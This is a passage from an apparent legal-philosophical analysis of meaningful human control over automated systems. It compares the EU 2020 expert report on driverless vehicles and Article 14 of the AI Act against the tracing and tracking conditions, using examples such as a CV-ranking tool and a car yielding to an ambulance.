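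The report does more to support tracing. It recommends that manufacturers and deployers make sure at least some of the people who develop a system are technically competent and know that others may demand an explanation from them. There should be forums where people can ask for these explanations, and the arrangement should not be too complex, opaque or unpredictable for those involved. The experts illustrated the difficulty with a single car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems, another supplier of machine learning, data from many other drivers, and separate agencies for standards, traffic and licences. Each party may be able to explain only a small part of what the car did.

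However, Recommendation 18 on its own narrows the recognition of responsibility. The group said explicitly that people who must explain a vehicle's behaviour need not be culpable or liable for it, so a developer could expect to answer questions about a vehicle without expecting to be blamed.

### At least one person who can fairly be blamed

The fullest statement of tracing is in Recommendation 19, on culpability. Under it, policymakers, manufacturers and deployers should design companies, organisations, networks and technologies so that each always has at least one person, and ideally more, with "sufficient power, knowledge, and expertise about the system". That person must also be sufficiently aware that others may react to them morally, and perhaps legally, if something goes wrong. They may work anywhere along the chain of design, development, control, regulation and use. The passage cites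 the 2018 paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in endnote 64.

Most importantly, Recommendation 19, like the 2018 paper, requires one person to have both knowledge of the system and awareness of their responsibility for it. In the paper's military case, the programmers had only the knowledge and the commanders had only the awareness. A car company would fail Recommendation 19 for the same reason if its engineers knew that a system fails in low sun but its managers accepted responsibility without knowing this.

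Bonnefon and colleagues also went beyond the 2018 definition of tracing. The definition requires one person in the design or use of the system, whereas Recommendation 19 calls for one in every organisation and technology involved. Recommendation 19 also includes power, which the definition does not. An engineer who knows about the problem with low sun, and knows that people will blame her for a crash, may have no authority to delay the launch. She would satisfy the definition but not Recommendation 19. The addition of power makes sense in a recommendation about fairness, because blaming her would be scapegoating.

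The group wanted to prevent both scapegoating and impunity. It gave two examples of scapegoating: blaming the user for a crash after a split-second handover, and blaming individual developers for choices that their employer ultimately made. Impunity arises when a developer could not reasonably have foreseen how a car would behave in some interaction and the user did not have the skill to control it, so nobody can fairly be blamed for the injury. The experts thought that large gaps in responsibility of this kind could make people feel helpless and look for a scapegoat.

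Companies should therefore train the relevant people and set up a clear chain of responsibility, not just appoint somebody to take the blame. The group also concluded that nobody should deploy technology that exceeds the human capacity available in the organisation or makes it harder to attribute responsibility. A bus operator with no one who understands its driverless buses would have to find or train such a person before putting the buses on the road.

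Recommendation 19 keeps all four parts of the tracing condition. It requires a human being, understanding and recognition of responsibility, and it allows that human to be anywhere in the chain. The word "sufficient" need not weaken the requirement of understanding, because the recommendation's purpose indicates that the person must understand enough for others to blame them fairly if they fail to prevent a foreseeable accident.

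The requirement that there always be at least one suitable person appears only in the full text of Recommendation 19, so an official in a hurry could easily miss it. For this recommendation, the group's list at the front of the report mentions only fair criteria for culpability and the need to prevent impunity and scapegoating. The table of first actions at the back adds that people should be aware that others may blame them.

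### A phrase confined to the endnotes

"Meaningful human control" occurs three times in the report, only in the titles of works cited in endnotes 59, 60 and 64. Endnote 59 cites a paper on drivers' behaviour to support the remark that users may lack the abilities, skills or motivation for their new role.

Some similar words in those chapters have other meanings. Recommendation 14 calls for the outcomes of algorithms to be "traceable", which means that people can find out how software reached a decision, not necessarily who is responsible for it. According to the discussion of this recommendation, human agency and oversight become weaker when people cannot get an adequate explanation. "Human agency and oversight" is a heading in the Commission's 2019 AI guidelines, which the group used as a source.

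The theory's influence on Recommendations 18 and 19 is documented under the tests for uptake, since the relevant passages cite the theory and one of its authors was the group's rapporteur. This doesn't show that his thirteen colleagues accepted the theory. The experts wrote that their report "does not engage in a philosophical or legal discussion of normative principles" and that they relied on principles already laid down in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Without any view about reasons-responsiveness, a lawyer could support Recommendation 19 because courts should not punish people for what they could not prevent, and an engineer could support it because a clear chain of responsibility makes products safer. If the group's work was largely translation, this may also be why the technical vocabulary stayed in the notes.

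### Two seconds before a curve

The report has no equivalent of Recommendation 19 for the tracking condition. The closest passages are in the chapter on road safety, and they address parts of the condition through human-factors research and fairness.

Recommendation 2 starts from the assumption that people will inevitably use some automated functions unsafely, intentionally or not. Designers should therefore allow for inattention, fatigue and other known human limits, and build systems that prevent unsafe use. The main example is the handover, when the car reaches its limits and the human has to take over. In a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, an automated system suddenly failed just before a curve, and participants had two seconds to react. None of them kept the car on the road. Professional truck drivers did well in other simulator studies, but the handover requests came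 in good time, in non-critical situations, and the drivers had to signal that they were ready before taking over. The expert group concluded that designers should always avoid sudden handover requests.

This matters for tracking because the driver is part of the system whose behaviour must vary with human reasons. Everyone in Flemisch's simulator presumably wanted to stay on the road, but with two seconds' warning that wish could not affect where the car went, even though each of them formally had the power to override the automation. Recommendation 2 makes the power to intervene more usable in practice by requiring enough time for people to understand the situation.

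Tracking would require more than this, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio show with the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. The car was on Autopilot, a function that steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car did respond to the driver in one sense, because it would have slowed down if he had braked in time. But it could not act on his intention to arrive safely, because it did not detect the lorry or, earlier in the journey, his inability to step in. If it had detected that he could not step in, it could have slowed gradually and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings.

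Recommendation 2 covers only part of this. It calls for clear and timely guidance to the driver, but it leaves systems that monitor the driver's state to further research, partly because they raise privacy problems. Because it concerns only safety, it also narrows tracking by limiting whose reasons count and how far the car must respond to them.

Recommendation 5 goes further, because it concerns people outside the car. Policymakers may require automated vehicles to behave differently around road users who suffer a disproportionate share of harm. Suppose cyclists account for 5% of the hours people spend on the road but 10% of the deaths, and cars are involved in many of those deaths. Manufacturers might have to show that their vehicles slow down near cyclists or give them more space, even if less vulnerable road users get less space as a result. Bonnefon and colleagues would allow this only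 if the car can reliably detect and respond to cyclists, and if the total harm to any other category of road user does not rise above its present level.

A vehicle built this way would have to behave differently depending on whether a cyclist was present, which is the counterfactual pattern that tracking requires. The recommendation again narrows tracking to a limited class of reasons, since a cyclist's interest in surviving counts but a pedestrian's interest in a pleasant street does not. Its wording is also permissive ("may require"), so policymakers could follow it without requiring anything. The German ethics commission's rules showed similar concern for vulnerable road users but did not call for cars to correct existing inequalities in this way.

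### A kerb and an ambulance

In the 2018 paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggested that an automated car must always follow the traffic rules. In Recommendation 4, the group instead treated the rules as a means to road safety, so that a car may sometimes need to break one. This arguably fits the tracking condition better than the 2018 illustration, because a car that obeys a rule when doing so defeats the rule's purpose is not responding to the rule-makers' reasons.

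The experts' example is a car that mounts a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. They proposed three ways of handling such cases but did not apply any of them to the example. Santoni de Sio later interpreted the three options as different answers to who is in control, but did not return to the kerb example. His interpretation can be applied to it. An automated car might be in a narrow street with an ambulance behind it, and the ambulance can pass only if the car puts two wheels on the pavement, which the traffic rules forbid.

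One option is for Parliament to change the rule so that automated cars could mount the kerb at walking pace for an emergency vehicle, provided the pavement is clear. The car would then break no rule. On Santoni de Sio's reading, control moves to the legislator and, insofar as legislators act for the citizens, to the citizens. But the car responds only to what the legislator foresaw. The new rule doesn't help, for example, if the vehicle behind is a private car taking a badly injured person to hospital.

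Another option is to hand the decision to a human, who may be in the car, at remote controls or in a centre that authorises exceptions. Santoni de Sio places control with this person, provided they have enough time and information to decide responsibly. The group added that nobody should receive a task that humans are unsuited for or that they have not been trained to do. A passenger who has just woken up would not qualify, nor would a remote operator whose cameras do not show the pavement. Unlike in the two-second curve example, a careful handover here would delay the ambulance.

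The remaining option is to let the car decide, for which the group and its rapporteur set different tests. The group would allow the car to break the rule if it can explain why, and would leave the justice system to judge whether safety justified this. Santoni de Sio would allow it only if the decision could demonstrably still be governed by the principles and reasoning behind a responsible human decision. Suppose a car's software mounts the kerb whenever it detects a siren close behind. If the pavement happened to be empty, the car could give a true explanation that a court would probably accept, and so pass the group's test. It would still fail Santoni de Sio's test, which is in effect the tracking condition, because it would have done the same with a child standing there.

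He writes that, with appropriate design, all three options make the system respond to selected human reasons and so put it under the control of different people. He does not say who is in control when the decision is automated. In the kerb case, it would presumably be the designers who decided how to weigh the ambulance against people on the pavement, and perhaps the authorities who approved the design.

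The group did not choose between the options, but said policymakers and researchers should find out which one suits which context. It also wanted researchers to study how far a machine can be expected to weigh one norm against another. The experts ruled out comfort and efficiency as reasons for breaking a rule, and they wanted every decision to break one recorded. Recommendation 4 therefore also narrows tracking, because policymakers could carry it out in full and still approve the car that reacts only to the siren.

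### What the rapporteur read into it

Santoni de Sio regroups the report's recommendations under eight philosophical themes, one of which, meaningful human control, is not a heading in the report. Under that theme he discusses inherently safe design (Recommendation 2), traffic rules (4), public understanding of AI (15) and the culture of responsibility (17). He puts Recommendations 18 and 19, which contain the report's citations of the theory's main papers, under responsibility instead, and does not mention meaningful human control there.

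His article therefore adds mostly to the side that the report covers thinly. He defines a person as being in control of a technical system when it responds to that person's relevant reasons, goals or intentions, and he uses this definition to interpret recommendations that the group had justified on safety grounds. The theory could plausibly have influenced Recommendations 2 and 4, since he was present at the group's discussions. But the sources cited for Recommendation 2 are studies of drivers, and Recommendation 4 cites his earlier article on the legal doctrine of necessity, which excuses breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm.

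He also drew conclusions about real crashes that the group of fourteen had avoided. The experts called recent crashes a "strong wake-up call" and cited a paper he had co-written on gaps in control. His own article goes further and argues that the drivers in the 2016 Tesla crash and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 lacked meaningful control. The vehicles, he writes, responded more to the goals of the manufacturers and regulators who had put automated driving on the road without making it safe for people to interact with.

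Santoni de Sio makes a smaller change to the group's guiding principle of responsibility. In the report, individuals and institutions should answer for the consequences of their actions when appropriate, and should have a fair chance to meet expectations. He summarises this as saying that human persons should remain ultimately responsible for how the vehicles behave. His version is closer to the tracing condition because it mentions only persons and leaves out institutions.

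### Reception

Mariya Gabriel, then the European commissioner for innovation and research, welcomed the report in general terms and encouraged researchers, policymakers and companies to follow up on it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New recommendations for a safe and ethical transition towards driverless mobility published* (2020).

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer transport, also welcomed the report but thought Recommendation 1 too weak on safety. Under this recommendation, each new model or update should reduce physical harm, or at least not increase it, compared with "an appropriately calculated benchmark based on conventional driving". Benefits such as less congestion cannot make up for additional injuries, and no category of road user may end up at greater risk. The report leaves the benchmark itself for later work. ETSC's *Ethics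 of automated vehicles* (2020) argues that the experts should have taken a stronger stance, and repeats the organisation's view that automated vehicles should be at least as good as most safe drivers. That standard is considerably higher, because a benchmark based on all conventional driving could include people who drive drunk or half asleep.

The law firm Jones Day presented the 2020 report to clients as guidance on data protection, under the title *European Commission Expert Group Issues Connected and Automated Vehicle Privacy Recommendations* (2021). That was reasonable for companies already subject to strict privacy law, but it shows how easily a reader could think the report was about something other than control.

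Philosophers and engineers have continued to develop the theory. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* applies it to streets that automated and conventional vehicles share, and proposes keeping people in control while giving drivers as little as possible to do. Delft has since published Suryana's thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026). Both address tracking, which the experts had largely left to further research.

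Evidence of use by regulators is much weaker. The experts hoped that a planned European partnership on connected and automated mobility would follow up on many of their recommendations, but that is not evidence that the report affected any legal text. The European Parliament's transport committee did not mention the report in its 2022 draft opinion on the AI Act, although Recommendation 19 contained wording it could have used to describe a person who understands the system, has the power to act and knows that others may hold them responsible.

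## Article 14 of the EU AI Act, clause by clause

Article 14 is the AI Act's main rule on human oversight, which means that people monitor a system in use and can interpret, override or stop it. The rule covers high-risk AI systems. Some of these serve a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or border control. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, sets out the rule in five paragraphs.

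The duties in Article 14 fall on the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 26(2) adds a duty for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Neither provision places a duty on the overseer, the person the deployer assigns to oversee the system. The Act therefore fits the 2018 account awkwardly, because the tracing condition depends on what an individual understands and recognises.

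### What the provider must make possible

Under paragraph 1, the provider must design and develop the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, which includes giving it a suitable interface. The provider owes this to the deployer and, through the deployer, to the overseer. But the paragraph does not identify any particular person, since a system with an excellent control room complies even if nobody ever sits there. It also limits the human's role to the period of use, so a designer does not count towards compliance, even one who satisfies the tracing condition.

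The Act does not define "effectively". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) interprets it as a minimum threshold, meaning that the oversight measures must be capable of achieving the purpose in paragraph 2.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph mentions in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It adds no separate duty, but it comes closest to settling whose reasons count. *Recital 73*, the final recital on oversight as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, keeps the proposal's phrase about a system being responsive to its operator. Paragraph 2 also protects people who never operate the system, such as a rejected job applicant.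 It still narrows tracking, because her reasons count only where her health, safety or fundamental rights are at risk. Even then, they are something for the overseer to aim at, and the system's output need not depend on them.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), illustrates the purpose of human oversight with an insulin pump in its non-binding guide to Article 14. A fault in the device distorts the blood readings, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. Human intervention could work well here because a doctor shares the patient's goal and may well notice that the dose is wrong before the patient takes it.

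Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build these measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure can add some tracking, for example if a CV-ranking tool withholds a score when it cannot read a scanned CV. But the provider may instead leave the tool unchanged and write in the manual that someone should check every tenth result. Paragraph 3 therefore guarantees no more tracking than human intervention provides.

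It also leaves knowledge divided between two organisations, as in the 2018 paper's military case, since the provider knows the system and the deployer knows the setting.

### Five abilities

Paragraph 4 is more specific and requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | What it contributes |
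|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | Understanding, for tracing |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias (over-reliance on the output) | Understanding of a human weakness |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Understanding, for tracing |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A partial substitute for tracking |
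| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure | A partial substitute for tracking |

AESIA groups items (a) and (c) as understanding and treats the other three as the overseer's autonomy. The European Commission's non-binding summary is even shorter, and mentions being able to "monitor, interpret, and override the system" with awareness of possible over-reliance. Neither version requires the system's behaviour to vary with anyone's reasons.

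Item (d) lets the overseer disregard an output "in any particular situation" and does not limit the grounds for doing so. An overseer can therefore act on a reason unrelated to health, safety or rights, such as an applicant's unusually good covering letter. In principle, any human reason can affect the outcome this way, but only if the overseer notices it, cares about it and has time to act.

Item (e) requires a safe halt, which an ordinary emergency stop does not guarantee. For example, an insulin pump that switches off may endanger the patient. The provider has to work out in advance what a safe halt would be, so the device's behaviour reflects a little of the designers' concern for the patient.

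Sterz and colleagues call the list in Article 14(4) a "loose collection" with little structural consistency. Its items range from a concrete stop button to an understanding of the system's limitations, which could mean many things. The list includes automation bias but not the many other psychological effects that can impair an overseer, such as exhaustion and hindsight bias. Item (c) covers interpreting the system's output, but no item covers its input. For example, a recruiter may know what a score of 62 means without knowing that the software failed to read the second page of the CV.

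### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a station camera against a database. The provider's measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the two may work for the same organisation, that one may be the person operating the system, and that recording their checks automatically in the system's logs could be enough.

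This is the strictest rule in Article 14 because the deployer must wait for people to act, whereas elsewhere people need only be able to intervene. It still narrows tracking, because the two people must verify that the face belongs to the person in the database but need not ask whether stopping that person is justified. A correct match therefore passes whether the person is a missing witness or a fugitive. For tracing, paragraph 5 requires that a human being can be identified, but not that they recognise their responsibility. Each verifier may assume that the other will have to answer for a mistake.

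There is a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone losing their liberty. In these areas, the second check does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so the system must have an overseer. Separately, under Article 26, police who search recorded material for a match may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

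### The person the deployer must find

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign that oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This retains the part of the tracing condition that calls for at least one identified human being.

The term "authority" goes beyond the 2018 definition of tracing, as "power" did in Recommendation 19 of the 2020 expert report. Whatever its origin, the term gives overseers a similar safeguard against scapegoating.

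"Support" is harder to define. It plausibly includes working equipment, access to someone who can answer technical questions, and enough time. But Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when implementing the oversight measures indicated by the provider, and the Act sets no minimum time per decision.

Article 26(2) also became more important in 2026, when the legislators weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Previously, all providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), they must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". That limit applies only to the general duty, so an overseer of a high-risk system must still have the necessary competence.

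### Understanding without moral awareness

On a quick reading, these provisions keep the tracing condition's requirement that someone understand the system, but omit its requirement that this person be aware of their own responsibility. They also seem to narrow the tracking condition to a power to override the system.

The first of these claims is true only if Articles 14 and 26(2) are read together. Article 14(4)(a) alone limits the requirement of understanding with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". As Sterz and colleagues point out, not every system will need every item in full. Article 26(2) requires, without that qualifier, that the deployer choose someone competent to oversee the system, and nobody can competently watch for a system's failures without knowing what it can and cannot do. The two provisions together therefore still require understanding, but the arrangement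 is somewhat fragile because a deployer cannot teach its staff what the provider has failed to explain.

Article 14 leaves out moral awareness. Only item (b), on automation bias, concerns how overseers view their own conduct, but it addresses a habit of mind. An overseer can know that people trust machines too much and still believe that any harm is the company's problem. The Act gives some grounds for this belief, because its fines for breaches of these duties fall on providers and deployers. AESIA writes in its guide that final responsibility for what a system does belongs to people at the provider and the user organisation, but a deployer that included this statement in its training course would be covering moral awareness voluntarily.

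One defence of the Act here is that people who receive formal authority over a system, and training in how it fails, will usually be aware that others will look to them when it does. This is probably true of a senior doctor but less obviously true of a temporary worker who approves results at a screen, even though the deployer has complied with Article 26(2) in both cases.

### Six hundred CVs in a day

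To test the claim about tracking, suppose a chain of garden centres uses an AI tool to rank job applications. In an eight-hour day the tool produces 600 outputs, each giving one applicant's score and place in the ranking. One recruiter oversees it, so she has 48 seconds for each output. The company considers it very important to hire people who garden, because customers come to its shops for advice. But the tool scores only qualifications and retail experience, and ignores anything applicants write about their hobbies.

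The provider can still supply all five abilities. Its course and manual explain what the tool scores, what it ignores and which file formats it handles badly, and a dashboard flags unusual results. A notice warns the recruiter against simply accepting the ranking, and each score comes with a breakdown by criterion. She can move any applicant up or down, or ignore the ranking and read the CVs herself. A stop button freezes the whole batch before any rejections go out, so every application stays open.

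None of this changes the ranking, which would be the same if the company had no interest in gardeners. The recruiter is the only part of the arrangement that can respond to the company's reason. She knows about the problem from the manual, but she might need two minutes to find a mention of an allotment in a CV and covering letter. At that speed she would check 240 applications in a day, and the other 360 would stay where the tool put them.

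Allowing the recruiter only 48 seconds may still break the law, since a court could decide that effective oversight requires a reasonable amount of time as part of the "necessary support". But the support has to be sufficient for the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the company gave her enough time to check the ranking for discrimination, it would have a good case that it had complied, and it still wouldn't have to give her any time to look for gardeners.

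Now suppose the provider rebuilds the tool. Its engineers submit pairs of CVs that differ in only one respect and adjust the software until the score rises for an applicant who keeps an allotment but not for one who lives in Garden Street. (A tool that only searched for the word "garden" would make the same kind of mistake as the image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.) The new tool responds to the company's reason in all 600 cases. However, it runs overnight, shows nobody the scores and sends the rejections itself, and the company cannot hold or reverse them.

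This tool fails paragraph 1 of Article 14 and items (c), (d) and (e) of paragraph 4. It would still be in breach even if the company had a head of recruitment who understood the tool thoroughly and knew that she would have to answer for it, which would satisfy the tracing condition.

The rebuilt tool may not fully satisfy the tracking condition either, because the company's reasons are not the only relevant ones. The tool could overlook an applicant's ten years running a community garden if the applicant described them in a way the engineers did not anticipate, whereas a recruiter with the power to intervene might notice them. The original and rebuilt tools therefore fail in different ways. A provider could avoid both failures by adding the five abilities to the rebuilt tool, but Article 14 requires only the abilities.

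### Reasons that risk management protects

Other requirements for high-risk systems do concern the machine's behaviour. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. These thresholds resemble the threshold of responsiveness that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted for statistical systems.

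Discrimination is a foreseeable risk of a CV-ranking tool. A provider might test for it by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and checking that the score stays the same. This is the counterfactual test from the tracking condition, applied to a fact that should not affect the score. If the provider then corrects the tool, the applicant's interest in equal treatment affects the ranking even when the recruiter never considers that interest. So the claim that the Act narrows tracking to a power to override is right about Article 14 but too strong for the Act as a whole.

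The tracking that Article 9 supplies is limited, though. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The provider can stop once it judges the remaining risk acceptable, even if the tool still has known faults. Above all, Article 9 protects only the same three interests as Article 14(2). Fundamental rights in EU law are broad and include the freedom to conduct a business, but a garden centre hardly loses that freedom by buying a tool that takes no account of gardening.

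Protected rights can also count against the employer's reason. People with gardens are probably older on average than people without them, so a tool that rewards gardening may put younger applicants at a disadvantage. Article 9 would require the provider to look into this, and its risk management rules might require the tool to give the employer's reason less weight, though no provision requires the tool to give that reason any weight. A defender of the tracking condition can accept this, because choosing which reasons ought to count is a separate moral judgement, and legislators have made part of that judgement here.

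### What makes an overseer effective

The recruiter example suggests that the five abilities are not enough to make oversight work. Sterz and colleagues, a group from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, describe in general terms what else is needed. They start from the claim that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

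The overseer must have causal power, which means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks this power if the stop button malfunctions or everyone else ignores the override. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A person may lose it through lack of sleep, or because watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is too dull for anyone to stay attentive. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions: they must want to reduce the risks while giving suitable weight to the interests of others. In the paper's example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system may have power, knowledge and self-control, but makes matters worse by deliberately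 overriding the high rankings of people of colour.

In the paper's terms, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, which leads to the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The notion of self-control comes from Fischer and Ravizza, whose work the 2018 account also builds on.

Sterz and colleagues find the conditions of causal power and self-control in items (d) and (e), and epistemic access in items (a) and (c). They write that item (b) bears on both epistemic access and self-control, and that Article 26(2) requires epistemic access and causal power. Finding self-control in items (d) and (e) seems generous, because the power to override or stop a system does not keep an overseer alert. For fitting intentions they see "little direct equivalent", because the Act regulates actions rather than motives. They concede that large fines encourage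 compliance, and that resisting automation bias may help to keep an overseer's intentions in line with the role.

That gap matters for tracking because Article 14 relies on the overseer to bring other people's reasons to bear on what the system does, and the overseer will do this only if they care about those reasons. The paper gives a hiring example of how good intentions can fail without malice. A manager has to reduce unfairness in an AI ranking and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If correcting the unfairness requires inviting some apparently weaker candidates, the manager has a reason not to correct it. The garden centre's recruiter would be in the same position if her bosses judged her by how quickly she filled vacancies.

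An overseer can have fitting intentions without the awareness that tracing requires, or the awareness without the intentions. She may sincerely want to protect applicants but never have considered that people might blame her, or she may be aware of the blame and care about nothing else. Sterz and colleagues say that feeling accountable can help or harm. It may make overseers more attentive, but if they have to report every override and doubt that they could justify one, they may leave a bad output alone. A legislator who added moral awareness to Article 14 would therefore have to make sure that overseers feel answerable for what they let through as well as for what they change.

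### Approving and intervening

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, approach Article 14 through the human's causal role. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective output without them. It is corrective if the system produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation, although the difference can look small in practice. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time.

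Baum and Laux classify human oversight as corrective. An overseer must also be systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and intervene, and be in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. A recruiter who has to click "approve" 600 times a day is therefore not an overseer just because the process would stop without her, since she may not be checking anything. Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared person who can intervene when necessary may protect people better than a person whose approval is a formality.

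The garden centre's recruiter probably has both roles. The original tool ranks applicants without her, so her role in the ranking is corrective. If nobody gets an interview until she sends the invitation, her role in the invitations is constitutive. Baum and Laux accept that one person may do both but warn of conflicts of interest, automation bias and a loss of critical distance. One of their remedies is to have someone else review the overall pattern of results. In the garden centre, a colleague who looked through a month of rankings would soon notice that keen gardeners ranked no higher than anybody else, which is hard to see from a single CV.

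They also describe an "anticipatory" form of corrective involvement, in which a person sets limits or parameters for a particular system in advance, sees how it behaves and then revises them. For example, nobody can intervene during automatic emergency braking, but someone may be able to adjust how sensitive it is. This comes much closer to tracking than a stop button does, because the person's reasons affect every later case. None of the five abilities in Article 14(4) clearly includes it. The ability to "intervene in the operation" of a system could perhaps cover changing its criteria, but a provider can comply without giving the garden centre any way to make the tool take gardening into account.

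The two-person check in Article 14(5) does not fit this classification easily. The Act lists it under human oversight, but it works as a gate because the deployer may not act on a match until two people have confirmed it. This is not a serious problem for Baum and Laux, who say they are not trying to define the Act's own terms, but it suggests that the legislators used "oversight" for whatever kind of human involvement seemed useful. Baum and Laux also note that their definition of an overseer is structurally similar to tracking and tracing, but they describe their account as deliberately more minimal because it doesn't depend on any particular theory of moral responsibility.

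### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed this to 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the reasons were delays in preparing standards and other guidance and in setting up national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the Annex III fields, so recruitment tools have the earlier date.

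Sources give different dates for the amending regulation because its adoption took several steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, according to a footnote in the Official Journal of the European Union. The official title carries the date 8 July, which EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) identifies as the date of signature. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

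Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has already put a high-risk system on the market by the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the whole model, even if only one unit was on the market by then. For example, if the provider of the CV-ranking tool sells one copy in November 2027 and does not change the design, a garden centre could buy another copy in 2029 and neither company would have any duties to the recruiter under Articles 14 or 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

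The amendments also reduce Article 14's reach over products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws in Section A of Annex I give equivalent protection, so that providers of those products can set aside some of the Act's requirements, potentially including human oversight. Machinery, which may well be the source of Article 14's stop button, has moved to Section B of Annex I, where cars have been from the beginning. Article 14 does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

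## Which oversight rules bind automated vehicles

A self-driving bus will normally count as high-risk under the AI Act, but neither its manufacturer nor the company that runs it has any duty under Article 14 or Article 26, because EU vehicle laws are listed in Section B of Annex I. For AI systems in Section B products, Article 2(2), as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies little more than Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112. Article 6(1) classifies the bus as high-risk, and Article 60a concerns testing in real-world conditions. Articles 102 to 112 do not require anyone to design the bus for human oversight or to appoint an overseer.

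### What "taken into account" can force

Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act work indirectly, by inserting clauses into other EU laws, such as those on tractors, ships and trains, about how the Commission should write technical rules under those laws. For automated vehicles, Article 109 adds a paragraph to Article 11 of Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's general vehicle safety law. Article 11 already empowered the Commission to adopt implementing acts on automated vehicles. In the 2024 text, reproduced in the European Union's *Art. 102 AI Act* (2024), the new paragraph covers implementing acts concerning AI systems that are safety components. When the Commission adopts such acts, "the requirements set out in Chapter III, Section 2" of the AI Act, which include Article 14, "shall be taken into account".

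This creates an enforceable but light duty. If the Commission wrote new rules for driverless buses without considering human oversight at all, a member state could ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul them. The Commission could probably defend itself by showing that it had considered Article 14 and explaining why buses needed different rules, because the Court usually leaves it wide discretion on technical questions. Recital 49 makes that defence easier, since under it the Commission should allow for "the technical and regulatory specificities of each sector" and not interfere with existing systems of approval and enforcement.

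The clause doesn't oblige the Commission to write new rules or revise existing ones, and the EU's main rules for driverless vehicles date from 2022, two years before the AI Act. The clause also places no duty on manufacturers or approval authorities, so a pedestrian hit by a driverless bus could not rely on it against either.

It also covers only half of what the AI Act requires on oversight, because the deployer's duty to appoint a competent overseer (Article 26(2)) is in Section 3. Even if the Commission copied all of Section 2 into vehicle law, that law would lack this duty and so would still narrow the tracing condition's requirement of understanding.

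### Four sets of rules for driverless vehicles

Vehicle law has its own rules on the roles of people and machines. Four recent sets cover vehicles that drive themselves for at least part of a journey without anyone watching the road.

| Rules | Who has duties | What they must know or be able to do | What must guide the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer | Run a safety management system that the authorities audit | Local traffic rules and the safety of people inside and outside |
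| Global regulation of June 2026 | The manufacturer | Manage and document safety, test the system, follow it up on the road | Technical safety requirements |
| German Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 | A technical supervisor, the vehicle's keeper and the manufacturer | The supervisor needs technical training, and can approve manoeuvres and switch the system off | Traffic law, with human life first |
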